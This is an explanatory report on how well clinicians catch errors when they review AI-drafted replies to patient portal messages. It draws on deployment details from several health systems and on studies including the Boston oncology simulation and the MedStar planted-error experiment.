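# How reliable is clinician review of AI-drafted patient portal messages?

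## How AI drafts reach the clinician and what review has to catch

Patient portals are secure websites and apps, linked to a clinic's or hospital's electronic health record, where patients look up test results, book appointments and write to their care teams. A portal message may ask for a refill, a signed form, an explanation of a blood test or advice about a new symptom. Clinicians answer them between visits and often after hours. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reported a 153% rise in patient-written messages from 2020 to 2025.

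Since 2023, a growing number of health systems have used large language models, programs that generate text from written instructions, to draft replies to patient portal messages. A clinician can use the draft, edit it or ignore it, but a member of the care team must send every reply, a step this report calls sign-off. Health systems offer sign-off as their main reassurance about the technology. A manager of the record system shared by BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis told WashU IT, "There is no automation without clinician approval." The protection sign-off gives depends on what the reviewer can see on the screen, which mistakes the draft contains, and how people behave when they check text that is usually fine.

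AI drafting of portal messages is now common in the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 42% used AI to generate portal messages. Of those, 77% relied solely on their record vendor's tool. Epic is the largest vendor, and over half of the surveyed hospitals use its system. The survey closed in October 2025, so the share in late 2026 is probably higher. A 2026 poll of executives at 120 health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), put adoption of draft replies at 36%, up 80% in a year. Adoption is lower among individual physicians, and a hospital can count as an adopter even if most of its doctors have never opened a draft. In the American Medical Association's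 *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians had AI-drafted portal replies in their practice, up from 9% in 2024.

### From the patient's message to the sent reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, gives the clearest technical account of how drafts reach the clinician. When a message arrived, Stanford's system forwarded it to Epic, where a cheap model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) classified it as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, or written instructions for the model. The software added the patient's message, the last clinic note and structured data such as name, age, department and allergies to the prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft. The clinician opened the message,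 saw the draft alongside it and clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply."

Stanford did not generate drafts for messages that were in languages other than English, had attachments or were sent on a patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages that staff answered, 75% had a draft available. Drafting has begun to expand beyond English. *Not 'built in a vacuum'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Spanish version of Epic's tool at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami.

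What the model receives varies a good deal between hospitals. In a 2023–2024 pilot at Ohio State, studied in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), the model received no clinic notes. For general messages, it had the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. For clerical messages, it had the name, pharmacy, medication list, employer's name and recent test results. The input was kept small because of privacy, technical limits and the price of each additional piece of text. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses a more elaborate scheme, described in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026). Its software sorts messages into 16 categories that can overlap. A question about changing a dose after a blood test falls under both "medication" and "results," so the prompt includes short blocks of instructions for each.

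Even a generous selection leaves out some information. A model that gets the last clinic note and an allergy list has no access to yesterday's phone call, an unfiled specialist's letter, or the clinic's unwritten habit of fitting in urgent cases at noon. Review can add value here because the clinician may know all of these, but the reviewer is not always the patient's own doctor. The Stanford pilot included physicians, nurses, clinical pharmacists and advanced practice providers (mostly nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Emory opens the tool to physicians, advanced practice providers and several grades of nurse once they have completed a training course, passed a quiz and attested that they understand the limits of AI. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one live deployment whose users included 14 medical assistants, who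 have much less clinical training.

The wording of a draft can make review harder. Emory's original prompt instructed the model to write as an experienced provider in the specialty who is "well acquainted with the patient," so a nurse who has never met the patient may be checking text written in the voice of someone who has. Some drafts also include a statement that they have been reviewed before anyone has reviewed them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a sample draft from San Diego that ends with a line stating that the message "was reviewed and edited by" the sender.

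### What can be wrong with a draft

It helps to sort errors by what a reviewer needs in order to notice them.

A wrong fact is a false statement about medicine or about the matter in hand. In one Ohio State case, the patient asked about donating a kidney and the draft gave information about donating blood. A reviewer can find such an error with general knowledge and a careful reading. Wrong patient data is harder to spot because the sentence looks plausible. For example, the draft may mention a drug that the patient stopped in March or an appointment that the clinic has since moved. Only someone who remembers the case or opens the chart will see the error. Outdated guidance was once correct. A draft might say that routine bowel cancer screening starts at age 50, which was the general American recommendation until 2021, when it dropped to 45. A reviewer whose knowledge is equally old will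 agree with the draft.

A draft can also omit something it should have contained. It may answer only one of the patient's two questions, or fail to ask how long a fever has lasted. The most dangerous omission is missed urgency, as when a patient describes a problem that needs care today and the draft offers an appointment next week.

Omissions seem to be the more common problem. Lee and colleagues had two physicians review 201 drafts, and 89 had problems with the information they gave. In 58 of the 89, at least one physician judged that the draft did not address what the patient needed to know. In 32 the draft made a wrong assumption about how the clinic works, and in 21 the information was wrong (a draft could have several faults). The drafts came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the absolute numbers are of little use today. The physicians also worked without the chart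 and assumed that the model had been given accurate data, so their count was unlikely to include errors caused by wrong patient data.

A more recent comparison had similar results. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated Epic's drafts for 51 messages below replies from two models the hospital managed itself. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness.

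An invented message shows why omissions are the harder errors to catch. A 58-year-old man writes: "I started amlodipine for my blood pressure two weeks ago and my ankles are puffy. Since yesterday my left calf is sore too and I get winded on the stairs. Would it be better to take the pill at night?"

Suppose the draft says that amlodipine is a water pill, so the patient should take it in the morning. Amlodipine is not a water pill, and most clinicians would notice the error because the draft states it explicitly and it contradicts something they know.

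Suppose the draft reads: "Ankle swelling is a common side effect of amlodipine. You can take it at night if you prefer, and raising your legs may help. We can talk about other options at your visit on the 14th." The draft answers the question kindly, and every sentence is acceptable, but it doesn't address the soreness in one calf and the new breathlessness. Together, these can mean that a blood clot has formed in the leg and traveled to the lungs, and this man needs emergency assessment today. A reviewer can verify every line of the draft and still send it. To notice what is missing, the reviewer has to go back to the patient's message, work out independently what a good reply would contain, and compare the draft with that, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

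Automated checkers face a similar difficulty. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a classification of draft errors at Stanford and used a language model to find them in over 1,500 messages. Giving the checker retrieved reference material improved its detection of problems in clinical completeness and in fit with the clinic's workflow, both of which must be judged against a standard from outside the draft. On 100 messages, the checker agreed with human reviewers more often with that material than without it, but still only 50% of the time.

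Health systems can also deliberately leave it to the reviewer to spot urgency. When Emory switched to GPT-5.1 in April 2026, drafts tended to add advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Emory's staff then instructed the model to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless another instruction calls for it. One argument for this is that patients soon skip a warning that appears at the end of every message. Emory's policy is also to telephone patients whose symptoms need investigation instead of relying on a written reply. But that policy works only if a person recognizes those symptoms in the patient's message, and a draft without a warning doesn't help the reviewer notice them.

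### Why careful people miss errors

Three habits of mind matter for this kind of checking, and each would lead to a different remedy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment. It leads a clinician to trust the medication named in a draft message without opening the patient's chart.

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a person's final answer, even when they edit the suggestion. A buyer who would have valued a used car at $6,000 sees a $9,000 price tag, bargains hard and is pleased to pay $8,000. An anchored clinician shortens the amlodipine reply, adds a sentence about salt and moves the visit forward two days, but the reply is still about ankle swelling.

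Vigilance decrement is the decline in attention when a person monitors something that is rarely wrong. A lifeguard at a quiet pool watches closely for the first half hour and much less closely after an hour. As models improve, errors in AI drafts become rarer, which gives the reviewer less reason to stay alert. The total number of missed errors may rise or fall, depending on whether the drop in attention outweighs the drop in errors.

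### Use, editing, catching and harm

Reports on these tools often conflate four rates: how often clinicians use drafts, how often they edit them, how often they catch errors, and how often patients are harmed. In a hypothetical clinic, software produces 1,000 drafts in a month, and 100 of them contain a serious error. Clinicians start their replies from 200 of the drafts, including 20 of the faulty ones. They edit 190 of the 200. Their edits fix the error in 8 of the 20 faulty drafts, and they send the other 12 with the error intact.

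| Quantity | What it compares | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Use (utilization rate) | drafts started from, out of drafts available | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Editing | drafts changed before sending, out of drafts used | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Catching | errors repaired, out of faulty drafts used | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Harm | patients injured, out of replies sent | unknown without follow-up |

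The miss rate is the share of faulty drafts that clinicians used without catching the error, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The residual error rate is the share of sent messages that still contain an error after review. For replies that began as drafts, it is 12 out of 200, or 6%. If the clinic divided its 12 misses by all 100 faulty drafts, including the 80 that clinicians never used, the miss rate would appear to be 12%. But clinicians also left 80% of the sound drafts unused, so their choice of drafts did not filter out errors.

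How often clinicians use drafts is a poor measure of the drafts' quality. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft," regardless of what happened to the text afterward. The two Ohio State physicians said they would use about 57% of the drafts for general messages and 45% of those for clerical ones, although nearly three-quarters of all drafts had at least one flaw in communication. They expected to make major edits to many of the drafts they would use, so their willingness to use them was not necessarily careless. Lee and colleagues nevertheless warned that working from flawed drafts risks anchoring and automation bias.

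Harm is the hardest outcome to detect from what a record system logs. A missed error injures someone only if the patient acts on the reply, or fails to act because of it, and nothing else intervenes in time. The man with the sore calf might go to the emergency room anyway because his wife insists. If he doesn't, and collapses three days later, the hospital that admits him may never connect the event to a portal message. A clinic therefore learns very little about its miss rate from hearing of no injuries.

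A high edit rate doesn't show that clinicians are catching errors, though it is a tempting substitute for the catch rate because software can compute it automatically and it tends to look reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that in live pilots there was a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them. But clinicians also edit to cut a stiff opening, add a phone number or make the reply sound like themselves. In the invented clinic, a 95% edit rate could accompany a catch rate of 100%, or of zero if every change concerned tone. A low edit rate can reveal weak review, because a clinician cannot repair a draft without changing it. If the staff had edited just 10 of the 200 drafts, they could have fixed at most 10 of the 20 errors. To measure the catch rate directly, somebody other than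 the reviewer has to know which drafts are faulty. Researchers can plant errors in test drafts, or independent experts can check the drafts and the sent replies afterward.

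## Radiation oncologists answering 100 simulated cancer messages

Assessing how well clinicians correct AI drafts requires knowing how dangerous the drafts are unedited. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) published an early set of judgments about this in *The effect of using a large language model*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They are a different team from the Stanford group that built the automated checker. The work dates from 2023 and used drafts from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the error rates describe an early tool. The findings about what doctors do with a draft may be less dated.

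The team, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, used invented patient records and messages. An oncologist wrote a few samples, GPT-4 generated 100 more in the same style, and the oncologist revised them until they were realistic. Half of the patients were on active cancer treatment. Each record included the patient's age, gender, diagnosis, medical history, treatments, medications and a summary of the latest oncology visit. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each message.

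Six radiation oncologists, all authors of the paper, took part in two rounds. In the first, each wrote replies to 26 messages from scratch. In the second, each received 26 new messages with drafts by GPT-4 and edited the drafts until they were clinically acceptable to send. In each round, two doctors handled 56 of the messages and one doctor handled the other 44, for a total of 156 replies. The researchers did not tell the doctors where the drafts came from, and in 48 of the 156 cases the doctor thought a human had written the draft.

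The study's preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), includes an example from the doctors' instructions. A 55-year-old man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer writes that he has been unusually tired for a week and has trouble finishing his daily tasks. The manual reply asks whether he has other symptoms and which tasks are hard, then explains that such tiredness is normal and usually peaks a week or two after treatment ends. GPT-4's draft offers five tips, including short naps and light exercise, and tells him to talk to his oncologist if the fatigue gets worse, but it asks no questions.

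### How dangerous the unedited drafts were

After editing each draft, the doctor rated the original version in a survey. Doctors judged the draft acceptable without changes in 91 of the 156 ratings (58%), saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%), and saw a risk of death in one (0.6%). Some summaries, including Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, combine the last two figures into 7.7%.

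These are shares of ratings, and 56 of the 100 drafts had two ratings each. The 12 most severe ratings could therefore belong to anywhere from 6 to 12 drafts.

The 7% figure comes from a question about how severe the harm would be if the unedited draft caused any. Doctors judged that such harm would be severe in about 7% of ratings, which does not mean that 7 in 100 patients would have been severely harmed. A separate question asked how likely the draft was to cause harm, and doctors chose "low" in 128 ratings (82%) and "medium" or "high" in the other 28. The news release from Mass General Brigham, the health system that includes the hospital, described 82% of the drafts as safe.

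Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the patient's problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. According to Mass General Brigham, they usually did not tell the patient to get medical care immediately. Wrong medical facts were rarely the problem. Harvard AIM attributes the errors to poor "clinical gestalt," meaning a doctor's overall sense of how sick someone is. The invented reply about amlodipine and swollen ankles had the same defect. Chen and colleagues concluded that a model's score on medical board exams, which mostly test knowledge, cannot replace evidence that its replies are safe.

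### Whose judgment ended up in the reply

The researchers also compared what the replies contained. An oncologist on the team coded every reply for ten kinds of content, including education about the condition, advice on managing a symptom at home, advice to come in urgently, questions for the patient, and statements that the doctor would do something, such as order a test. A second physician independently coded 50 of the replies, and the two agreed well.

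Manual replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ detectably from that in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it differed sharply from that in the manual replies (p < 0.0001). When two doctors answered the same message by hand, their agreement on content was barely above chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.10 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When two doctors edited the same draft, the average rose to 0.52.

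Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring. The doctors seemed to have adopted some of the model's assessment along with its wording. If they had used the drafts only as a faster way to phrase assessments they had already made, the content of the edited replies should have stayed close to that of the manual ones, but it didn't.

The researchers also offer a more benign explanation. Much of the added text was education and self-care advice that busy clinicians don't have time to write, and the doctors may have read it, found it sound and left it in for the patient's benefit. The task also encouraged them to keep acceptable sentences they would never have written themselves. They were instructed to modify the draft, and the study had no equivalent of the "start blank reply" button in Stanford's system.

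One way to test the two readings is to check what the edited replies leave out. If the doctors were only accepting the educational content in the drafts, the edited replies should contain that content plus everything the doctors would have written by hand. If the drafts influenced their judgment, the edited replies should leave out some decisions the doctors would have made on their own.

Doctors were less likely to state that they would take a clinical action, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test, when they edited an AI draft than when the same doctors wrote the reply themselves. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, because "I'm ordering a blood test" is five words and the edited replies ran to 160. The doctors might still have ordered tests without mentioning them.

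The evidence for anchoring is weaker for urgency, where most of the danger lay. Two doctors had replied to 56 of the messages, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, once with each doctor's replies. Edited replies recommended urgent care less often than manual replies, but the difference was statistically significant in only one comparison (p = 0.018 and p = 0.18). The difference for non-urgent visits was not significant in either comparison.

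The preprint also breaks down the doctors' agreement by type of content:

| Content of the reply | Agreement, manual replies (kappa) | Agreement, edited drafts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| What to do if symptoms change | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Managing the problem at home | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Advice to seek urgent care | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| An action the doctor will take | −0.12 | −0.02 |

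Agreement rose sharply on education and contingency plans, as would be expected if both doctors left the same paragraphs of the draft in place. It fell on urgent care, where it should have risen if both had simply adopted the draft's assessment of urgency. Kappa is unstable when few replies contain the content being rated, so 56 pairs can't settle the point. But Chen and colleagues also found that "to come in" was among the phrases doctors most often added to drafts, so at least some of them were overriding the draft's advice.

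The study's design limits how strongly it can support either interpretation. No doctor answered the same message both ways, so the comparison is between groups of replies, and the doctors wrote all the manual replies first. The study also had no set of correct answers, so the manual replies that sent patients to the emergency room may have been overcautious, and the edited replies may have been right not to send them.

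A later experiment helps to interpret this result. In 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write management plans for difficult cases (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, since revised). In one condition, the physicians could consult GPT-5.4 in a chat window. Their plans improved, but they left out many appropriate recommendations that the chatbot had made, whereas the oncologists' replies resembled GPT-4's drafts. The physicians had to add the chatbot's advice to their plans themselves, while the text of a draft stayed in the reply unless the oncologist removed it. General deference to AI would not explain both results, which suggests that the oncologists' replies resembled the drafts partly because the text was already on the page, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

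In the Boston study, the doctors probably kept much of the drafts' educational content because it was useful, but the drafts probably also led them to leave out some actions they would otherwise have promised. It is uncertain whether the drafts made them less likely to recognize an emergency.

### Whether the dangerous content survived editing

The researchers did not measure whether the doctors' edits removed harmful errors. The survey's harm questions covered only the original drafts, and nobody rated the edited replies for harm. The nearest available evidence is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It was larger for drafts that the doctors considered more harmful, but neither heavy editing nor a high edit rate proves that a doctor fixed the error.

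The doctors who rated the drafts had also edited them. A doctor who overlooked a danger while editing would probably overlook it again in the survey a minute later. The 7% therefore counts mainly the dangers that doctors noticed, and the study cannot show what share of dangers they missed. A later team avoided this problem by planting errors in drafts for primary care physicians.

### Harm ratings since GPT-4

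Few researchers have rated harm in portal drafts since then. Only a few of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed in 2025 did so, mostly with GPT-4 or older models. In one of them, five urologists saw minimal harm in GPT-3.5's answers to 100 patient messages but considered only 47% acceptable.

The closest recent comparison, also in radiation oncology, is the Mayo Clinic's *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. Clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from the two models the hospital managed itself, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's drafts. The 58% for GPT-4 in 2023 falls between these figures, but Mayo's messages may have been harder because the researchers selected ones that called for clinical judgment.

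The Mayo drafts still contained errors. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended a PSA blood test every six months, which was inappropriate for that patient. One Gemini draft included medication information that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test. The researchers did not check systematically for such errors and could give no error rate. Clinicians agreed much less about a draft's correctness (kappa of 0.25) than about its empathy (0.61), which is a reason for caution about any harm rate based on one or two raters per draft, including the 7% from Boston.

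Other researchers have counted harm in related text. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 chatbot answers to patients' primary care questions. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (October 2026) covers common questions after spinal surgery. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and ran most of their tests in spring 2026.

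| Source | What the raters judged | Share with potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 drafts for invented cancer patients, 156 ratings | 7.7% severe harm or death |
| *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* | Answers from four chatbots to 222 questions | 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe |
| Wu and colleagues | Advice from 24 AI systems on specialist consultations | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, severe harm |
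| *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* | 30 answers from each of three chatbots | None for ChatGPT or Claude, 2 of 30 for Gemini |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions differ in difficulty and the studies applied different standards. In the spinal surgery study, a single low score from one of three raters was enough to flag an answer. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if three physicians had all rated it severe, but their automatic grader was strict about omissions and often penalized a model for a step that its answer only implied. A result of zero in 30 is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

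Even so, the best current systems probably produce fewer dangerous drafts than GPT-4 did. A rate of 2.9% is low for cases in which a doctor had felt the need to ask a specialist, and giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of them. But the worst system in that comparison had more than eight times the rate of the best, so a hospital's risk depends heavily on which one it uses. In one case, a woman with metastatic melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after reacting severely to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medication.

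The typical kind of error has changed less than the error rate. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. Researchers at Dartmouth saw something similar in portal messages when they compared clinicians' replies with drafts from models that included versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The drafts frequently introduced errors and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. GPT-4's reply to the tired lung cancer patient had the same gap.

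Language models may now overstate urgency rather than understate it, however. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reused the Boston team's 100 cancer messages to compare triage decisions by language models and clinicians. The models recommended a visit much more often than clinicians did, and all but one almost never suggested managing the problem at home. Triage is a different task from drafting a reply, so the result may not carry over to portal drafts. If it does, doctors anchored by the drafts would miss fewer emergencies than they might have with GPT-4's drafts, but would call in more patients who could safely have stayed at home.

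## Twenty primary care physicians and four erroneous drafts

The Boston researchers could count only the dangers that their doctors noticed. Joshua Biro, a human factors researcher at the MedStar health system, and his colleagues avoided that problem by giving physicians drafts containing errors that the team already knew about. Their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, is still the most direct test of whether clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted portal messages.

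Twenty practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area took part in the study, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they came from 13 clinical sites. Each physician answered 18 messages from fictitious patients by editing an AI draft and "sending" the result. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed those errors, then surveyed the physicians about the drafts.

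### The four errors

The errors were either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

One inaccuracy was a misspelled drug name. A misspelling matters more when another drug has a similar name, as with hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety, and hydralazine, for high blood pressure, but most misspellings would still make clear which drug the doctor meant. The count of misses for this draft may therefore include some physicians who noticed the typo but didn't think it mattered.

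Another draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. American recommendations on who should get which dose have changed repeatedly. A physician can catch this kind of error only by knowing the current guidance or looking it up.

In a third draft, the model missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The problem resembles the one in the invented amlodipine message, where every line of the reply could be accurate and the patient could still stay home.

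The last error concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the body has so little insulin that it burns fat instead of sugar and acids build up in the blood. It is often the first sign that a child has type 1 diabetes, and it can kill without prompt hospital treatment. It commonly causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a stomach virus, although great thirst and frequent urination point to diabetes. The draft offered generic information about stomach viruses, which can be sound for a child who has one but would have delayed this child's treatment by hours.

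### What the physicians sent

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, as epocrates reports. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis, so that error was at the top of the range. The average physician missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. (The figures don't quite add up. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, the misses come to at least 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. The gap is less than one miss.)

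Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or 7 to 9 of the 20, sent each erroneous draft without changing a word. Subtracting them from the total who missed the error leaves a group who edited the draft and sent the error anyway:

| What happened to an erroneous draft | Physicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent with no edits | 7 to 9 |
| Edited, but error not adequately corrected | 4 to 8 |
| Error corrected | 5 to 7 |

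Physicians edited 55% to 65% of these drafts but corrected the error in only 25% to 35%, so a hospital that tracked only edits would have overestimated how often they corrected errors. Roughly half of the physicians who edited a given draft (between 38% and 64%) fixed the error.

The two groups who sent errors may have failed in different ways. A physician who sent the stomach virus reply unedited may have skimmed it, or may have read it closely and agreed. A physician who reworded it had evidently engaged with the text but still kept the diagnosis, as anchoring would predict. Some in this second group may also have noticed the problem but corrected it too weakly, since the scoring was based on whether the edit was adequate.

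After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 16 that they reduced cognitive workload, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. All but one physician had just sent at least one faulty draft, including at least 17 of the 18 who trusted the drafts and at least 14 of the 15 who thought them safe. At least four physicians trusted the drafts without agreeing that they were accurate.

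These answers are understandable as a judgment of all 18 drafts, since 14 had no known error, but they are a poor guide to safety. A physician who misses an error has no reason to rate the draft lower for it, so survey answers can be favorable whether reviewers catch most errors or very few.

### How much 20 physicians and four errors can establish

With only 20 physicians, chance could have affected these results substantially. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with an observed count. One standard method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/20.

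For the errors that 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 43% to 82%. The lower limit is 43% because, if that were the true rate among physicians like these, the standard error would be 11 percentage points and 65% would lie almost exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. The upper limit comes from the same calculation, with 65% lying below the true rate. For 15 misses, the interval runs from 53% to 89%.

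Even the most favorable of these figures, a miss rate of 43%, is bad for a safety control. The exact rate is very uncertain because so few physicians took part, but there is little doubt that similar physicians reviewing these four drafts under the same conditions would miss many of the errors.

The choice of errors is a bigger source of uncertainty, and the intervals don't cover it. Nearly all the physicians might have caught a draft recommending ten times the usual dose, and almost none a plausible but wrong date for a past blood test. The two-thirds figure is an average over four particular errors. It would apply to live drafts only if they contained a similar mix of easy and hard errors, which nobody has shown. In the Ohio State drafts, for example, failures to address what the patient needed to know far outnumbered wrong facts, while the MedStar physicians apparently saw two errors of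 each kind.

That even split allows a rough comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the MedStar result this way: physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is surprising because omissions should be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues at Stanford call them notoriously hard to address, and Biro and Ratwani write in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content.

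The MedStar result doesn't refute them. Twenty physicians each read two drafts of each kind, giving only 40 readings per category, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points. The particular errors also narrowed the gap. The inaccuracies were hard to catch because one was a typo that looked trivial and the other required current knowledge to recognize. The omissions involved two emergencies that every primary care physician has learned to recognize, so the physicians would probably have missed subtler omissions more often.

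The gap is much clearer for software. Fox and colleagues tested language models as checkers of clinical notes, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight designs, the checkers scored the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. People may be better than these checkers at noticing omissions, but two omissions in one experiment are weak evidence of that.

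The physician who corrected all four errors may also have been either unusually careful or lucky. If all 20 physicians were equally good and each had a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, the chance that at least one would catch all four is about 22%. The study therefore can't show whether some physicians are reliably better at catching errors, which a clinic would want to know before choosing who reviews drafts.

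A second experiment with different errors would resolve more of this than having more physicians read the same four drafts, but nobody appears to have published one, although Guo and colleagues counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Most of those studies used simulated or de-identified messages. The 23 studies that Hu and colleagues tabulated measured outcomes such as draft quality, how often clinicians used the drafts and how long replies took, and none tested reviewers with planted errors. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues collected published figures on how well people detect omissions, and they cited the MedStar study but no replication of it.

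The most similar study is a pilot from October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected a language model's recommendations in 21 fictional cases, and the researchers had decided in advance which recommendations would be correct. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is simpler than correcting a reply and involves no editing, the stage at which 4 to 8 of the MedStar physicians went wrong on each draft.

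*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a growing number of studies in which doctors often overlook mistakes in AI-generated medical material. But for portal messages, direct measurements of this problem still come largely from these 20 physicians.

### Why the physicians missed them

Biro and Ratwani offer four explanations, all drawn from earlier human factors research. The first is automation bias. The second is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, which is similar to vigilance decrement. The third, confirmation bias, would make physicians less critical of a draft that matches their expectations. The fourth is functional fixedness, which they use to mean that a ready-made answer makes it harder to think of less likely alternatives. This overlaps with anchoring. Medical Economics also lists burnout and workload.

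All of these are plausible, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them. That would have required varying something between groups of physicians, such as the share of faulty drafts, the time allowed or whether the physician saw the draft before forming an opinion. The wider literature has a similar gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this.

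The researchers suggested that vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine. But 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, and 22% is a high rate for errors that are supposed to surprise a reviewer. Eighteen messages is also a short session for physicians who, by Biro and Ratwani's account, receive almost 50 a day. If attention had already lapsed under those conditions, it should lapse further in a live inbox, where serious errors are rarer. It is equally possible that vigilance had little to do with the result. Placing the same error early in the session for some physicians and late for others would help to decide between the two explanations.

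Overload is a weaker explanation for the missed errors, at least in its simplest form, because the physicians were answering messages in a simulation, not between real appointments. Long-term exhaustion or habits from years of hurried inbox work could still dull a doctor's attention. But the researchers wrote that overextended physicians eagerly adopt any technology that promises relief, which may explain the favorable survey answers better than the missed errors. Experiments that vary the advice or the time pressure are better suited to isolating these causes.

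Anchoring and confirmation bias fit the ketoacidosis case well. A virus is a far more likely cause of vomiting in a child, so the physician may already have suspected one before the draft suggested it. The signs of diabetes would then have had to outweigh both the draft and the physician's first guess.

The two inaccuracies don't need that explanation. People overlook typos in any text, including their own. A physician who hadn't kept up with vaccine guidance would have approved the outdated advice no matter who wrote it, and might have written the same thing without a draft.

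These differences affect how well each proposed remedy would work. Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that doctors know to verify them. This could well have helped with the misspelled drug. It would not have helped with the child with ketoacidosis, because the draft did not mention diabetes, and highlighting other parts might even have drawn attention away from the omission. Biro and Ratwani also want training materials to warn clinicians about the problem. A warning might help with all four errors, but they offer no evidence yet of how much or for how long.

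### The missing comparison with unaided physicians

No published account of the study describes a group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on what the reader wants to learn from the study.

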